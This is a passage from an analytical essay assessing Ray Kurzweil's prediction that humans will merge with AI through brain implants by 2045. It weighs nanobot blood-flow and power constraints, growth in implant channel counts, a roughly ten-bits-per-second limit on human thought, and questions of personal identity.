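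Nanobots in the brain's capillaries could obstruct blood flow. A human brain has around 600 kilometres of capillaries, so if one nanobot served each of Kurzweil's 300 million pattern recognisers, there would be a nanobot about every two millimetres. Capillaries usually branch at least every tenth of a millimetre, so roughly a few per cent of the segments between branches would contain a nanobot. In mice with a form of Alzheimer's disease, white blood cells block only about 2 per cent of the brain's capillaries, yet blood flow and memory improve quickly when the blockages are cleared. The nanobots would therefore have to leave the vessels, as Sarkar's devices did, or take up very little of their width.

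Power is the other difficulty. The Pennsylvania and Michigan robots run on about 75 billionths of a watt each. Three hundred million of them would use 22 watts, slightly more than the brain itself uses, and would turn it into heat inside the skull. Better electronics could greatly reduce the power each one needs, but a nanobot that transmits would also have to do more than those robots do.

### How fast the number of channels is growing

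Kurzweil would expect progress here to be exponential too. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers had recorded at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The number of electrodes in human implants has grown slightly faster, from 96 in the first BrainGate participant in 2004 to 1,024 in Arbaugh in 2024, or one doubling every 5.9 years.

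The table starts from Neuralink's 1,024 channels at the end of 2026. The third target is one channel for each of Kurzweil's pattern recognisers, and the last is one for each of the neocortex's roughly 16 billion neurons.

| Target | Time needed, doubling every 7 years | Doubling every 5.9 years | Doubling time needed to arrive by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 channels | 23 years | 19 years | 5.8 years |
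| 1 million | 70 years | 59 years | 23 months |
| 300 million | 127 years | 107 years | 13 months |
| 16 billion | 167 years | 141 years | 10 months |

If channel counts kept growing at past rates, an implant in 2045 would have about ten thousand channels. It is hard to say how many a merger of brain and computer would need, but 300 million is a sensible order of magnitude. The corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that lets the two halves of the brain work as one mind, has about 200 million.

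The number of electrodes is also an imperfect measure of the number of neurons recorded. In an earlier version of the BrainGate analysis, only about 36 per cent of electrodes picked up clear spikes on average. Some electrodes, though, detect several neurons at once.

Channel counts could grow faster than they have in the past. The price of sequencing a human genome fell by about 99.997 per cent in the roughly 18 years between Kurzweil's two books, halving about every 14 months. If channel counts doubled that quickly, they would pass a million in the late 2030s and reach tens of millions by 2045, still well short of 300 million. In June 2025 Neuralink planned to reach 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, which would require doubling the count every ten months from Arbaugh's operation onwards. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to avoid electrodes altogether by using ultrasound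 and specially designed molecules.

Laboratories could replace their genome sequencing machines whenever better ones came out, but a new brain implant needs animal tests, surgery on volunteers and years of observation. Neuralink took almost eight years from its founding to its first human implant and nearly three more to get permission for a pivotal trial. At that pace, there is time for about two generations of implant by 2045, and each would need roughly 30 times as many channels as the last to reach a million. Companies can improve a device between trials, and regulators may speed up once they have approved a few. Even so, it is hard for a technology to double every two years when the studies it needs may last longer than that.

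On public acceptance, Kurzweil responds that 20 years ago people didn't expect to carry a phone everywhere either. This is a reasonable point about attitudes, but phones were useful to healthy people from the start, and anyone who regretted buying one could easily stop using it.

### Ten bits a second

More channels may not make people much quicker. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human thought and action run at about ten bits a second. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information. They get similar figures for speaking, playing video games and memorising a Rubik's cube. Our senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second.

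By the same method, Harrell's 56 words a minute come to about five bits a second and ordinary speech to 13. Neuralink measured Arbaugh's cursor control at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. The two scales differ slightly, but the figures suggest that today's implants are already within a factor of two or three of the limit. A million channels could make implants more reliable and less tiring to use, but would not let someone dictate a thousand times faster if the person can't think of the words any faster.

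Andrew Pruszynski and Britton Sauerbrei replied that the brain works at more than ten bits a second, because Zheng and Meister leave out much of what it does without our noticing, such as the constant corrections that keep us upright. Kurzweil could add that his link would bypass speech and movement and connect directly to the neocortex, which carries far more information. This is a good reply if the bottleneck lies in the muscles or in the steps that control them. But if the bottleneck is that the brain settles on one thought at a time, the virtual layers would be idle most of the time.

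Getting information into the brain has a similar problem. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and that a large area of cortex is devoted to interpreting them. An implant would have to outperform the eye to be worth the surgery. He thought the slow part was understanding the information, which a faster connection would not speed up.

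A person limited to ten bits a second can still direct a great deal of computing, since a one-line request can set an AI working for hours. This extends what a person can do, but it requires only a phone. It may be the kind of merger Bostrom and Marcus du Sautoy had in mind when both seemed to treat some synthesis as inevitable. In Orf's article, du Sautoy compares the synthesis to the Copernican revolution, because people would have to accept that they are not the only beings with a high level of consciousness. Bostrom can doubt implants and still expect a hybrid future of some sort.

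### Whether the result would still be a person

If the link worked at full speed and expanded minds millions-fold by 2045, the brain a person was born with would supply less than a millionth of the expanded mind. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the nonbiological part would predominate by the 2030s, so he accepts the arithmetic, but he regards the whole as the same person, extended.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the mind of someone with memory loss, if he relies on it as readily as others rely on their memories. On this view, a thing can belong to a mind if it is tied closely enough into the person's thinking, and a link to the neocortex would be tied in more closely than any notebook. Such a link might change a person greatly, but people also change enormously between the ages of five and fifty, and we still consider them the same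 people.

Susan Schneider, another philosopher, used Kurzweil's own theory to argue against him in *Artificial You* (2019). Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, which is why he thinks the material of the brain doesn't matter. But if you are your pattern, a change big enough to multiply your intelligence by millions could produce a different pattern, and so a different person. A defender of Kurzweil can answer that the pattern would change gradually, but many small changes can still add up to a large one.

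In his Scientific American article, Kurzweil imagines copying his brain into a computer and notes that the old Ray would still be there, so the copy is presumably someone else. He then asks how a brain enhanced a millionfold by implants would differ from an equally enhanced machine built on a copied brain. If they would differ very little, it is hard to explain why only the enhanced brain would still be the original person. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* raises the related question of who you are if part of your identity is stored in the cloud.

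The bandwidth of the link between brain and cloud affects how much of the reasoning the person would do. With a narrow link, the thinking would happen in the cloud and the person would receive the conclusions. The brain could take a real share in the reasoning only if the link were very wide. Someone could be happy with either arrangement, but the first looks more like having an assistant than a larger mind.

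### The years between 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects AI to match people 16 years before the merger is complete. His forecast depends on that order, because his 2024 book says people will engineer the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". That help could speed up the work considerably. AI already decodes the signals from today's implants, and better AI might design smaller electronics or find a way to guide them to healthy tissue. But it would still have to learn from living brains, and few people have implants so far.

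The delay matters because AI would keep improving in the meantime. At the rate Kurzweil currently gives, one doubling every 16 months, a dollar would buy 4,096 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2029. Even if the first working link came in 2035, a dollar would already buy more than 20 times as much computing as in 2029, when he expects AI to match humans. If better software or an intelligence explosion added to this, the gap would be much wider.

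Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI. "It won't be us versus AI," he says in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. That may be true of 2045, but not of the 2030s, when on his own timetable AI is already superhuman and most people have no link to it. The builders of the interface would have to trust superhuman AI to help them design something that goes into people's brains. People would therefore need some way other than the merger to make sure AI was safe before they joined with it.
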